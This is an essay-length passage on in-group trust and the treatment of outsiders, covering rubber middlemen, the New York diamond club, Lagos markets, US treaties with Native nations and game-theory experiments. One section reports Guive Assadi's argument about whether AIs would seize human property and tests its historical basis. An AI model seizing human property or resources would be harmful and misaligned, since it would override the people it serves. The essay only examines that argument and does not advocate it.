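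Foreign merchants in Bruges could move to another port together, but Jewish lenders had no home city to organize a boycott, and moving did not always help them. The bishop of Bamberg and the burgrave of Nuremberg agreed to share what they took from Jews who fled from one ruler's territory to the other's.

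## Close-knit trading groups in modern markets

In 1969 Janet Landa, a doctoral student, began fieldwork in Singapore and West Malaysia. According to Eggertsson (2017), she wanted to know why Chinese middlemen from a single dialect group, the Hokkien, dominated the marketing of rubber from small Malay producers. These dealers ranked possible partners by social closeness, starting with close kin. They gave credit to insiders and asked outsiders for cash, though no religious text required this double standard.

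*A Theory of the Ethnically Homogeneous Middleman Group* (Landa 2016), a reprint of Landa's main article, describes such a group in its subtitle as an alternative to contract law. The dealers helped one another protect contracts, pass on news and settle debts. Landa also gives ten case studies of rubber firms that began small and grew large. Because all ten succeeded, they show how the arrangement could help a firm but not how many firms failed under the same rules.

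The cash rule could cost an outsider most of his profit. Suppose a dealer buys rubber for 1,000 and sells it two months later for 1,050. With two months' credit, he earns 50. If he has to pay cash and borrows the 1,000 at 2 percent a month, he pays 40 in interest and keeps 10.

This is exclusion, and cash removes one opportunity for exploitation, because a Malay grower paid on the spot cannot lose his money to a dealer who defaults. He still has to trust the dealer's scales and judgment of quality, and the credit rule does not show whether those were honest.

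### What a closed network gains and loses

A group that trades only among its members gives up profitable deals with outsiders. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *Persistent Parochialism*, model why people might do this even without favoring their own kind or disliking strangers. They argue that members of a close-knit group can more easily find out who cheats.

Bowles and Gintis cite a study of Thailand in which traders bought and sold raw rubber, whose quality nobody could judge at the point of sale, through personal relationships, but traded wholesale rice, whose quality a buyer could easily check, impersonally.

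In the model, traders meet in pairs for a single deal. Two honest traders earn *b* each, and two cheats earn *c* each. When a cheat meets an honest trader, the cheat earns *a* and the honest trader earns *d*. Trading in the anonymous market outside the network earns 0, and *a* > *b* > 0 > *c* > *d*. Each member of the network follows one of three rules: he always cheats, always deals honestly, or asks other members about his partner and refuses to deal if they say the partner is a cheat.

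The outcome depends on *s*, the chance that asking around gives the right answer. If a network has *x* members, each of whom knows κ others personally, and second-hand reports are right with probability τ, then

*s* = κ/*x* + (1 − κ/*x*)τ

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = −1 and *d* = −2, the network can sustain honest trade only if *s* is above about 0.73. In a network of 40 where each member knows 20 others and second-hand reports are right 60 percent of the time, *s* is 0.8. About 71 percent of members ask around, 19 percent trust everybody and 10 percent cheat, and a meeting with another member is worth 0.57 on average. Some cheats survive because some members never ask and reports are sometimes wrong.

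Members of a network of 27 have better information than members of a larger one, with *s* at about 0.9. Only 5 percent of them cheat, and a meeting is worth 0.79. But it is harder to find a buyer in a small group. If members find a partner half the time in the smaller network and 80 percent of the time in the larger one, they earn 0.40 per attempt in the smaller network and 0.46 in the larger. Above 60 members, *s* drops below 0.73 and honest trade collapses.

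Admitting more diverse members makes useful trades more likely, but it lowers τ because members understand each other's reports less well.

In Bowles and Gintis's model, a network member who deals with an outsider counts as an outsider himself. They argue that he has no reason to break this rule secretly, because the outsider has no reputation within the network to protect and the deal would be no safer than one in the anonymous market. The model therefore explains why members exclude outsiders, but it cannot show whether they exploit outsiders more than other people do, because it assumes that everybody in the anonymous market cheats.

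### The New York diamond dealers

The diamond trade depends heavily on trust. Dealers routinely hand over stones and wait a month or two for payment, even though courts can do little about someone who leaves the country with them. Benham, in a review of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce*, notes that a single employee may hold untraceable goods worth $30 million a pound.

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club using its bylaws, court cases and conversations with dealers. The club had 2,000 members, who handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. It belonged to a world federation of twenty such clubs, or bourses. Dealers made a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche".

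Members had to bring their disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, who received about 150 complaints a year and ruled on 30 to 40 of them. The arbitrators kept a ruling secret if the loser paid promptly. If the loser did not pay within ten working days, the club posted his picture and the ruling on its wall and informed every other bourse. This could put him out of business almost at once.

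The threat of losing future business may not deter theft. Suppose a broker carries stones worth 500,000 and handles ten such parcels a year at a 1 percent commission, earning 50,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, his future commissions are worth 450,000 today, so he gains by stealing the stones.

Richman's *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006) explains why brokers seldom steal. Most brokers and cutters were ultra-Orthodox Jews who had little money of their own. A thief would lose his place in a community that controlled synagogue honors, admission to selective schools and his children's marriage prospects. In the example, these benefits need to be worth only a little over 50,000 to him to keep him honest. Established dealers had a different reason to be honest, because their children would inherit the family's reputation along with the business. This gave even a dealer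 about to retire something to lose.

### How the dealers treated non-members

There is ample evidence that the club excluded outsiders. An applicant needed two years in the trade, and his picture hung in the club for ten days so that members could object to him. Members' relatives could join more easily. Richman reports that newcomers without a family sponsor were deeply distrusted. In 1951 the club faced an antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War.

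A dealer from out of town could trade in the hall if a member introduced him and accepted full financial responsibility for his debts there. The member collected 1 percent of the value of every deal the visitor made. Club members vouched by choice and were paid for it, whereas medieval towns had forced neighbors to answer for a debtor.

Whole communities could also enter. Indian dealers made up 2 percent of the club in the late 1980s and about 15 percent by the time Richman wrote. They came disproportionately from the Jains of Palanpur, a religious minority with family firms and close communal ties of its own. This supports his view that the trade excluded people less for being non-Jewish than because nobody could hold them to their promises.

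The dealers told Bernstein that they treated members and non-members exactly the same way and looked only at the other person's reputation. She reasoned that if arbitration had mattered to them, they would have charged non-members more or asked them for cash. But she did not compare actual prices, so the claim of equal treatment rests on the dealers' own accounts.

She finds it believable because a non-member who hoped to join the club needed a good reputation among its members. That gives non-members a reason to be honest with members, but it gives members no reason to be honest in return.

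The club would arbitrate a non-member's complaint only if the member agreed. Members often agreed, because a lawsuit would make the quarrel public and damage a dealer even if he had done nothing wrong. An outsider could therefore get a hearing by threatening to sue. If the outsider won and the member paid promptly, the club officially kept the matter secret, and other outsiders might never learn that the member had cheated anyone.

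Richman says that communities in the trade punish their own members for cheating outsiders, because the community's good name brings wealth to all of them. This would be in-group policing, but he mentions it only in a footnote and gives no cases. The claim is most plausible for brokers and cutters. If ultra-Orthodox brokers began stealing from the dealers who entrusted stones to them, those dealers would hire others, and the whole community would lose work.

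### Customers at the end of the chain

Someone buying an engagement ring has much less protection. He buys diamonds rarely, cannot judge them, and hears none of the dealers' gossip. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, who published a weekly list of diamond prices. The official reason was that he had spoken badly of the industry to the press, but according to Bernstein the real reason was the list. Price lists had helped retailers learn what wholesalers paid for stones. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, and the club settled and readmitted him. He later became one of its arbitrators.

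The club tried to keep outsiders ignorant, which is different from lying to them, but its price list may have helped retailers mislead customers. List prices were usually 15 to 30 percent above what dealers paid. One explanation Bernstein offers is that a retailer could quote the list price and let a customer think he was getting a bargain. A customer who paid 1,000 for a stone listed at 1,250 would believe he had saved a fifth when he had saved nothing.

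Customers also cannot tell where a stone was mined. Many refuse to buy "conflict diamonds", whose sale pays for brutal wars in Africa. De Beers, the company that long controlled most of the world's supply, estimated that these were 4 percent of the market, but the American and British governments suspected the share was much higher. These stones evidently reached buyers who would not knowingly have bought them.

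This evidence of exploitation is weaker than the evidence of exclusion because it concerns the whole industry and does not show that members of the New York club lied to anyone. But it suggests that strict honesty about debts between dealers can coexist with much looser standards toward the public.

### What weakened the dealers' arrangement

Rapaport's case made the club more cautious about discipline. The case had led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the club was restraining trade, and the club feared that expelling too many members would prompt another investigation. By 1992 it expelled a member only after a court had confirmed the arbitrators' decision. Lawyers, once rare at hearings, had become common, and the arbitrators had grown reluctant to depart far from New York law.

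Diamonds also became easier to judge in the late 1970s, when the Gemological Institute of America began issuing certificates that graded polished stones. People with little expertise could then enter the trade. This fits the model of ethnic networks, in which trading with insiders has little advantage once buyers can check quality themselves. Bowles and Gintis expected such networks to grow more important, because modern economies produce more services whose quality is hard to check, but the diamond trade moved in the other direction.

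Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes three further pressures. Low-wage Indian workers displaced better-paid ones in the West. Consumers demanded scrutiny of networks that had always been secretive. De Beers began selling directly to consumers, bypassing the middlemen.

A good reputation is worth less in a shrinking trade. If the broker in the example expects his commissions to fall by a tenth every year, his future income is worth about 213,000 today, less than half the earlier 450,000. His community would then have to provide incentives to stay honest worth nearly 290,000, instead of 50,000. Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that trust among the merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

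### Market associations in Lagos

Government interference made the diamond club's discipline harder to enforce, but it seems to have had the opposite effect in Lagos, Nigeria. Most traders there belong to associations that run their markets. Some keep order, while others extort money from their own members.

For *The Politics of Order in Informal Markets* (2020), Grossman surveyed 1,179 traders in 199 markets. She chose them at random from more than 50,000 shops she had counted, according to Good Authority's *Africa's informal markets have far more structure and self-governance than you'd think*. Her survey is much firmer evidence than ten successful firms or the recollections of diamond dealers. An earlier version, which Grossman released in 2016, also drew on 68 market leaders and 55 government revenue collectors.

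She found that associations supported trade where the government actively interfered with them, but not where it left them alone. She argues that a leader who faces a predatory politician needs to make credible threats of his own, which he can do only if the traders support him. This gives him a reason not to extort from them. A leader of a strong association who has no politician to fear lacks that reason.

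Suppliers, who are outsiders to the association, appear to respond to this difference by excluding some insiders. Traders in markets with strong but unchecked associations were less likely to get goods on credit. A supplier may reasonably fear that a leader will take the money before the trader can repay the debt, or will not help collect it.

A leader who needs his traders' support has good reason to help them get credit, and so to make them pay their suppliers. If one trader defaults and the supplier then refuses credit to 50 others in the market, those 50 will want the leader to punish the defaulter. A passing customer who is cheated on weight has less influence. He can tell his friends to avoid the market, but if he blames only the one stall, its neighbors may gain his business, and they have no reason to complain to the leader.

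## United States treaties with Native nations

In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. In 1838 it sent soldiers to drive them out of what was left. Like a cheated customer in a Lagos market, the Cherokee had little power over the party that wronged them, a government with a far larger army. But a government makes promises to many partners, and some of them might trust it less after seeing it break one.

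Foreign governments and bankers were the insiders in this case, because the United States wanted their recognition and money. If they trusted the United States less after it removed the Cherokee, that would be spillover from outsiders to insiders. Other Native nations were outsiders like the Cherokee, but they also made treaties with the United States, so their distrust could have raised the price of its next land purchase.

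### From Jefferson's policy to the forced march

The young United States had no large army and feared that Native nations would side with a European power. A 1790 law barred anyone from buying Native land except through a public federal treaty. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruding settlers, and that he would rather send troops against the settlers.

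As president, Jefferson encouraged Native people to take up American methods of farming, expecting that they would then need less land and sell the rest. In 1802 his government promised Georgia that it would buy out Native title to land in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In 1803 he wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native men fall into debt, because they would then give up land to pay it off.

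The Cherokee did much of what Jefferson had wanted. They farmed, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper, but they refused to sell more land. Georgia extended its own laws over their territory, and the discovery of gold there made the land more valuable. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which provided money for exchanging Native land within the states for land west of the Mississippi. Many Americans heard of the plan and objected to it, and the House of Representatives approved the bill by only 102 votes to 97.

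The Cherokee sued Georgia in the Supreme Court, but in 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall held that they were a "domestic dependent nation" and could not sue there as a foreign state. Georgia also jailed a missionary for living among the Cherokee without a state license. In his case, *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

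In 1835 federal commissioners signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who were willing to move. The Cherokee government, led by John Ross, had not authorized them and protested that the treaty was invalid. The Senate ratified it in 1836 by one vote. Two years later the Army rounded up most of the Cherokee who remained, about 16,000 people, and forced them to travel to what is now Oklahoma. A common estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps or on the way.

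This was exploitation, because the United States broke its guarantee and justified doing so with a contract it knew the other side's government had rejected.

### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

Up to this point, the United States had bought most of its land from Native nations, though often on harsh terms. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) try to explain why war later replaced purchase. In their model, settlers and Native nations both prefer a peaceful deal as long as it leaves them better off than fighting would.

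*Raid or Trade?* compared the number of treaties with the number of battles in each decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. It also reports that battles rose sharply after the Civil War while treaties ceased. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, puts the turning point at about 1830.

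Anderson and McChesney explain the change partly by the difficulty of bargaining. Eastern nations mostly farmed, and their neighbors recognized their boundaries, so settlers knew what they were buying and from whom. According to The American Conservative, the Plains peoples followed the bison and found it harder to enforce claims to particular land. Anderson and McChesney also attribute the change to the standing army. Early settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, but later ones could ask Washington for troops. Professional officers also gained promotions from war.

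Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the nation that lives there. If the settlers do their own fighting, they have an even chance of winning and each side loses 20 in the war. The settlers can then expect 30 from fighting and the nation 10. If negotiating costs the settlers 5, they will pay up to 65 for the land, and the nation gains from selling at any price above 10.

Now suppose the Army fights for the settlers and wins nine times out of ten. The war costs 40, but the settlers bear only 5 of that, so they can expect to gain 85. If bargaining with a people whose boundaries are unclear costs 20, a treaty would give the settlers only 80 even if the land were free, so they press for war. Settlers and taxpayers together would gain 50 from the war and 70 from a treaty that bought the land for 10, so the war the settlers prefer leaves the country as a whole worse off.

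Military strength also makes land cheaper when nobody fights. If negotiating still costs 5, settlers who can expect 85 from a war will pay at most 10, down from 65. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), a thesis on American treaties with Native nations, concludes that the government used its superior strength to reduce the prices it paid.

Counting treaties and battles is an imperfect way to tell trade from force. Such a count would include the Treaty of New Echota as a bargain but leave out the Army's removal of most of the Cherokee, because there was no battle. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes the period after 1812 as a "buyer's market" in which Native people rarely had any option but to sell, and says buyers often obtained their consent by fraud and duress.

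*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) summarizes the political scientist Arthur Spirling's 2012 work measuring treaty terms. He collected about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911, including some that Congress never ratified. He converted them to machine-readable text and measured how similar their language was. He then placed each agreement on a scale from less to more harsh, with the help of documents that historians already regarded as typical.

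The terms of United States treaties with Native nations became harsher in the 1820s, when the United States was growing stronger and Native nations weaker. Historians often treat 1871 as the turning point, because Congress then stopped the president from making such treaties and gave the House of Representatives more say in the agreements that followed. Spirling found little evidence that this changed the terms. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

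His scale measures how harsh a treaty's terms were, so it is evidence of exclusion only in the sense of worse terms. It does not show which promises the United States kept, because the government could honor a harsh treaty or break a generous one. The scale also suggests that Native bargaining power was already declining when Jackson became president in 1829 and continued to decline during his presidency.

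### Whether other Native nations stopped dealing

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that Indian removal was irrational even for a selfish United States. In his account, Jefferson's policy was working for the Cherokee, but Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because the government could not keep settlers off their land. Other Native nations then found it much harder to take American offers seriously, which made the Indian Wars worse. Assadi uses this history to argue that AIs would have reason not to seize human property.

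In an interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi goes further and says that nations farther west would no longer do business with the United States and would fight to the death. He also concedes that Jefferson planned a "semi-coerced sale", which weakens the contrast between the two presidents.

Native nations had united over broken promises long before Jackson. In the 1780s American settlers kept moving onto land that treaties had reserved, and by 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Delaware, Shawnee and others had formed an alliance called the United Indian Nations. A confederacy in the Ohio country defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791, and Jefferson wrote his letter about the cost of an Indian war the following spring. At that time Native nations could punish the United States for breaking its word.

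Native nations had less success after removal, but they kept making treaties. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1,410,000, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. The same year, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million.

The United States did not keep its promises to either group. The Senate rejected the California treaties and kept them secret, and the Native nations that had signed them lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that the reservations included mineral land, and that the whole Army could not have kept miners off it. In Minnesota the government failed to pay the Santee Sioux what it owed them, and they went to war when their crops failed in 1862.

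Treaty-making continued for thirty years after the forced march, until Congress ended it. American Indian's *1871* counts about 368 treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868, which Congress agreed to keep honoring. The continued treaty-making contradicts Assadi's claim that western nations refused to deal, although the nations in California may not have known what had happened in Georgia.

But signing a treaty does not prove that a nation trusted the United States. In the example, a nation that fights the Army has one chance in ten of keeping land worth 60 and loses 20 in the war, so on average it ends up 14 worse off. If it is offered 10 for the land and thinks there is only an even chance of being paid, selling is still worth 5. Even a promise it doesn't believe at all is better than the war, so its distrust costs the buyer almost nothing.

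Some nations could refuse, at least for a time. By 1838 officials were pressing Native communities in Michigan to move west, and one group replied, "We do not wish to go West: we object to it entirely." Only 651 of roughly 8,000 people moved. Some of those who stayed used the payments for land they had already ceded to buy plots at public sales. They may have learned from what happened to the Cherokee, but they also had their own reasons to stay home. Lower demand from settlers for land in Michigan than in Georgia also helped them stay.

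In 1868, the Lakota signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for them, after fighting that had led the Army to abandon its forts along a road through their hunting grounds. An Army expedition under George Armstrong Custer found gold there in 1874, miners followed, and by 1877 the United States had taken the hills.

Assadi is right that there were more battles after removal, but this does not show that removal caused them, because over the same decades the Army grew and settlement reached the Plains. In 1862 Congress also granted land to a transcontinental railroad along a route that crossed Native territory. In the clearest cases of a broken promise leading to war, such as the Santee Sioux war of 1862, the people who fought were those to whom the United States had made the promise. These are cases of bilateral retaliation and do not show that one nation fought because of what had happened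 to another.

Removal may still have been a bad bargain for the United States as a whole. But Georgia's settlers received the land, while the federal government paid for the soldiers and any later wars, so the people who pushed hardest for removal had little reason to care about its cost.

Native nations were also in a weaker position than the German merchants who could leave Bruges together and take their trade elsewhere. Refusing to trade punishes someone who needs the other side's cooperation, but settlers could take land without the cooperation of Native nations.

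### European governments and lenders

There is little sign that European governments trusted the United States less after removal. Britain signed a treaty with it in 1842 that settled the Maine border, and another in 1846 that divided the Oregon country. Some Europeans disapproved of removal, but their governments kept making agreements with the United States.

The best evidence that European opinion mattered comes from the war of 1862 in Minnesota. Military courts sentenced 303 Native prisoners to death, and President Lincoln allowed the execution of only 38 of them. According to an Independent Institute essay that is hostile to Lincoln, his government feared that hanging all of them would give European powers an excuse to help the Confederacy. Lincoln told the Senate that he had separated men who took part in massacres from those who had only fought in battles. Even if fear of Europe played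 a part, it concerned the executions and not the unpaid money that had helped to cause the war.

Lenders reacted strongly when Americans broke promises to repay them. Eight states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their debts in the early 1840s. In 1842 European bankers refused a loan even to the federal government, which had not defaulted, much as a Florentine court might hold one Pisan responsible for another's debt. The forced march four years earlier seems to have provoked no comparable refusal. Georgia, which had defied the Supreme Court over the Cherokee, was not among the defaulting states.

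Most of the states that had defaulted later resumed payment. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones 2002) cites the economist William English's explanation, which centers on expectations about reputation. Foreign creditors could not sue the states in federal court and so had no legal way to make them pay, but the states expected to need credit again. These bondholders mostly got their money, while the Cherokee lost their land even though their side had won in the Supreme Court.

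### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones argue that a state has more than one reputation. States keep some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others, and it would be irrational for their partners to ignore this. Many scholars of international law have assumed something like a single reputation, so that a state that breaks its word to one partner worries all the others. Scott Barrett, whom Downs and Jones quote, thinks a single violation may set off a "general erosion in law abidance".

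They compare a state to a teenager you have known since he was a child. He has always done the jobs you paid him for, but now he makes a mess of building your website. You would not let him teach your daughter programming, but you would still trust him to look after your house.

The cost of keeping an agreement changes over time, for example when a recession makes free trade unpopular. In a bad year, a state will keep only the agreements it gains a lot from. Downs and Jones conclude that a broken agreement should worry a state's other partners only if the same kinds of pressure affect their own agreements and the state values those agreements no more than the one it broke.

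Suppose the United States gains 100 a year from its agreements with Britain and 10 from a treaty with a Native nation, and the cost of keeping either one varies between 0 and 50. It will always keep its agreements with Britain, but it will break the treaty whenever the cost rises above 10. When it does, the British learn nothing about their own prospects, but another Native nation whose treaty is worth 8 to the United States learns that its own treaty would have failed that year too.

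This reasoning fits removal well. Settlers' demand for land, and sometimes gold, made treaties harder to keep in Georgia, and later in California and the Black Hills, but it did not make American bonds harder to repay. Native nations therefore had good reason to fear that the United States would break its treaties with them next, while bankers in London had no similar reason to fear a default. Downs and Jones note that reputation in such cases protects powerful states most, because their partners value good relations with them.

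European governments may simply not have cared what happened to Native people, many of whom they ruled as colonial subjects. The record would look much the same in that case, so it supports Downs and Jones but does not prove them right.

Later research suggests that a reputation can be powerful even if it covers only one subject. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of lending to governments, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that lenders judge a default by its circumstances. They think worse of a government that defaults in good times than of one that defaults in a crisis, and they think better of a government that pays during a crisis. The American states' experience in the 1840s fits his finding that lenders watch closely how governments treat lenders.

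Legal scholars disagree about how much reputation leads states to keep their commitments. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner used Downs and Jones's argument to question how much it helps uphold agreements among many states. Andrew Guzman discusses the possibility of separate reputations but still treats reputation as a major reason states obey international law.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law article on security commitments, offers a different reply. It argues that a state that breaks such a commitment damages its reputation as a treaty partner and also shows a lack of restraint that other states find threatening. On this view, spillover depends on whether other states feel threatened. That could explain why removal had so little effect in Europe, since it gave no sign that the United States would attack a European power.

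Third parties sometimes punish a state for wronging others, as many governments did when they imposed sanctions on South Africa over apartheid. Downs and Jones do not count this as an effect of reputation, because the governments wanted to change South Africa's conduct and were not worried that it would break its agreements with them. For people who cannot punish a powerful state themselves, though, such help may matter more than other governments' doubts about the state's reliability.

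### Tasmania, where Britain recognized no treaty partner

Downs and Jones also distinguish a state's reputation for keeping agreements from its reputation for being honorable. Britain, for example, began settling Tasmania in 1803 and made no treaties there, so it had none to break. Its colonial secretary, George Murray, still worried about its honor. In 1830, as settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians fought over the land, he warned that wiping out the Tasmanians would leave "an indelible stain upon the character of the British Government".

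Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that made sense for the people who carried it out. He argues that British and Tasmanian societies were extremely unequal and that the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom Britain could negotiate. But in the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, whom the colonial government employed to make contact with the Tasmanians, persuaded most of the survivors to leave their land. About 200 went to Flinders Island, and by 1847 fewer than 50 were still alive there. Other Tasmanians survived elsewhere, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

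In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with Robinson and the governor, not as prisoners, and had kept their side of it. Robinson had made his promises by word of mouth, so they had no treaty to show her.

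## Experiments on how people treat outsiders

Historical records seldom show why a group ignored a member's treatment of an outsider. For example, European governments may have thought the removal of the Cherokee had no bearing on their own treaties with the United States, or they may not have cared what happened to Native people. Experimenters can distinguish between such explanations by keeping the stakes the same and changing only which group the other person belongs to, or who knows which group that is.

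### Simple games and meaningless groups

Most of the experiments use one of a few games, usually played for small sums of real money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between himself and another player, who has no say.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide how much of their money to give the other, and the experimenter increases the gifts. Suppose each has 100 yen and the experimenter doubles whatever they give. If both give everything, both end up with 200, and if neither gives anything, both keep 100. But each player does better by giving nothing, whatever the other does. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver ends up with 0 and the other with 300.

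In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending the money resembles paying a merchant in advance. A second player who keeps everything comes close to exploiting his partner, but he has usually promised nothing. Giving outsiders less in these games is therefore mostly a form of exclusion.

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues created "minimal groups" to remove the history that people bring from real groups. The experimenter sorts people by a trivial preference, often for paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Members of a group do not work together or share any winnings, and the group ends with the experiment. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* recounts that Tajfel's subjects favored their own group when giving out points to anonymous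 members of both. Many researchers have repeated the result, and some have tried the method on AI agents.

In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled studies of cooperation with insiders and outsiders, some of them on natural groups. People cooperated more with insiders by 0.32 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. For example, if gifts had a standard deviation of 30 yen, insiders would get about 10 yen more on average. If the gifts also followed a bell curve, a random gift to an insider would be larger than a random gift to an outsider about 59 percent of the time.

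The difference in how people treated insiders and outsiders was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where the other player cannot affect the chooser's earnings, and 0.42 in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player can. People therefore favor insiders more when insiders can return the favor.

### Whether the partner knows

The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people in any group expect favors to be returned, perhaps by someone other than the person they helped. On this view, they are generous to insiders to build a good reputation. They do so by habit, even in a group that will last only an hour, because a bad reputation usually harms them more than an unnecessary gift does.

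Yamagishi and Nobuhito Jin tested whether people favor insiders because they expect favors in return. In their 1997 experiment, some players in a prisoner's dilemma knew that they and their partner belonged to the same group, and that the partner knew it too. Others knew that their partner was an insider, but also that the partner did not know their group. Only players in the first condition favored insiders. Someone who simply liked his own group would have favored insiders in both conditions. The result fits Yamagishi's explanation, because an insider who doesn't know that you belong to his group has no reason to favor you, so you can expect nothing back.

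The same reasoning applies to gifts in the dictator game, even though the recipient cannot repay them. *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2008) compared the two conditions in this game, and the results again supported Yamagishi's account. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also found stronger favoritism when both players knew each other's groups than when only one did.

One later experiment found an exception among men. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, had 133 Hokkaido University students play a prisoner's dilemma in same-sex sessions of eight. Each student played six rounds with 100 yen a round. In two rounds, students did not learn their partner's group, which gave a baseline.

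When both partners knew, men gave insiders about 14 yen more than the baseline and outsiders about 2 yen more. Women gave insiders about 10 yen more and outsiders the same as the baseline. When only the giver knew, women treated insiders and outsiders alike. Men still gave insiders more, although they did not expect insiders to give them more in return. Yamagishi and Mifune suggest that men tend to support male coalitions, which earlier experiments with mixed groups had not shown. Most but not all of the favoritism in these studies thus depends on expected return.

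In their review of other research, *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) report consistent evidence that people expect more cooperation from insiders, but mixed evidence that they care more about their reputation among insiders. In several experiments, people became more generous when their reputation was at stake, and the increase was about as large toward outsiders as toward insiders.

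In one experiment, 604 people in Japan rated imaginary donors who had either given money to someone or refused. Participants thought worse of a donor who refused a person with a generous record than of one who refused a person with a stingy record. They took the recipient's record into account whether they were judging insiders or outsiders. When the donor had given money, the record mattered somewhat more if donor and recipient were both insiders. People can evidently judge conduct outside their own group when an experimenter gives them the facts. However, participants gave up nothing by rating an imaginary donor, whereas refusing to do business with a useful partner would mean losing the benefits of that trade.

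### News that stays within the group

Traders seldom have full information about outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda (2012) show in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* that this alone can produce favoritism toward insiders, even if everyone judges insiders and outsiders by the same standard.

In the model, people meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Each group has a shared opinion, good or bad, of every person in the population, but groups do not compare opinions. With a small probability *μ*, a group records the wrong opinion. Donors help anyone their own group thinks well of and refuse everyone else.

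How a group views outsiders depends on the rule it uses to judge donors. Under a rule known as "simple standing", a donor gets a bad name only for refusing a person in good standing. Under "stern judging", he also gets one for helping a person in bad standing. Suppose *μ* is 1 percent and half of all meetings are between members of the same group. Under either rule, a group thinks well of 99 percent of its own members. It thinks well of 97 percent of outsiders under simple standing, but of only 50 percent under stern judging.

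Mistakes spread under stern judging. Suppose the Genoese wrongly think badly of a Pisan whom the Florentines respect. A Genoese merchant refuses to help the Pisan, and the other Genoese approve. The Florentines conclude that the merchant is bad, so one of them refuses to help him. The Genoese, who think well of their merchant, now condemn the Florentine.

The 50 percent can be derived in a few steps. Let q be the chance that a group thinks well of an outsider, and assume that groups think well of all their own members. Under stern judging, an outsider earns a good name when his own group and the group judging him have the same opinion of the person he dealt with. If that person belongs to one of these two groups, his own group thinks well of him, so the two agree with probability q. If he belongs to a third group, they agree with probability q² + (1−q)², treating their opinions as independent.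 The value of q therefore stays the same only if

q = q² + (1−q)²

which is true when q is 1 or 1/2. But perfect agreement does not survive mistakes. If q slips to 0.98, two groups agree about a member of a third group only 96 percent of the time, which pulls q down further, until it reaches 1/2.

An outsider's chance of having a good reputation is then no better than even, however well he behaves. The cause differs from that in the Maghribi model, where merchants could believe an outsider's complaint and still have no reason to act on it. Here everyone is willing to help a deserving outsider, but groups cannot tell which outsiders deserve help, so sharing records between groups would largely solve the problem.

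Simple standing treats outsiders much better, but it is less stable. When half of all meetings are within the group, it survives only if the recipient of a favor gains less than twice what the helper gives up. Above that ratio, people who help everybody do better than people who check reputations first, and once everybody helps unconditionally, people who never help can take over. Stern judging resists people who help everybody because it gives them a bad reputation.

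### Favor to insiders or harm to outsiders

Someone who gives an insider 60 and an outsider 50 may be favoring the insider or penalizing the outsider. Researchers can tell which by comparing both amounts with what people give a partner whose group is unknown. In the Hokkaido experiment, outsiders received no less than partners of unknown group did, even from men. Students who gave more to insiders also tended to give more to outsiders, but there was no clear relationship among men when both partners knew each other's groups. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled the research and also concluded that discrimination comes from favoring insiders.

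Imagawa and colleagues also found that people cooperated less with outsiders in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (2026). They had 287 people in Japan choose between two options. The safe option paid 100 yen whatever the partner did. The cooperative option paid 200 yen if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. Participants chose the cooperative option 78 percent of the time with insiders, 71 percent with people whose group they did not know, and 66 percent with outsiders.

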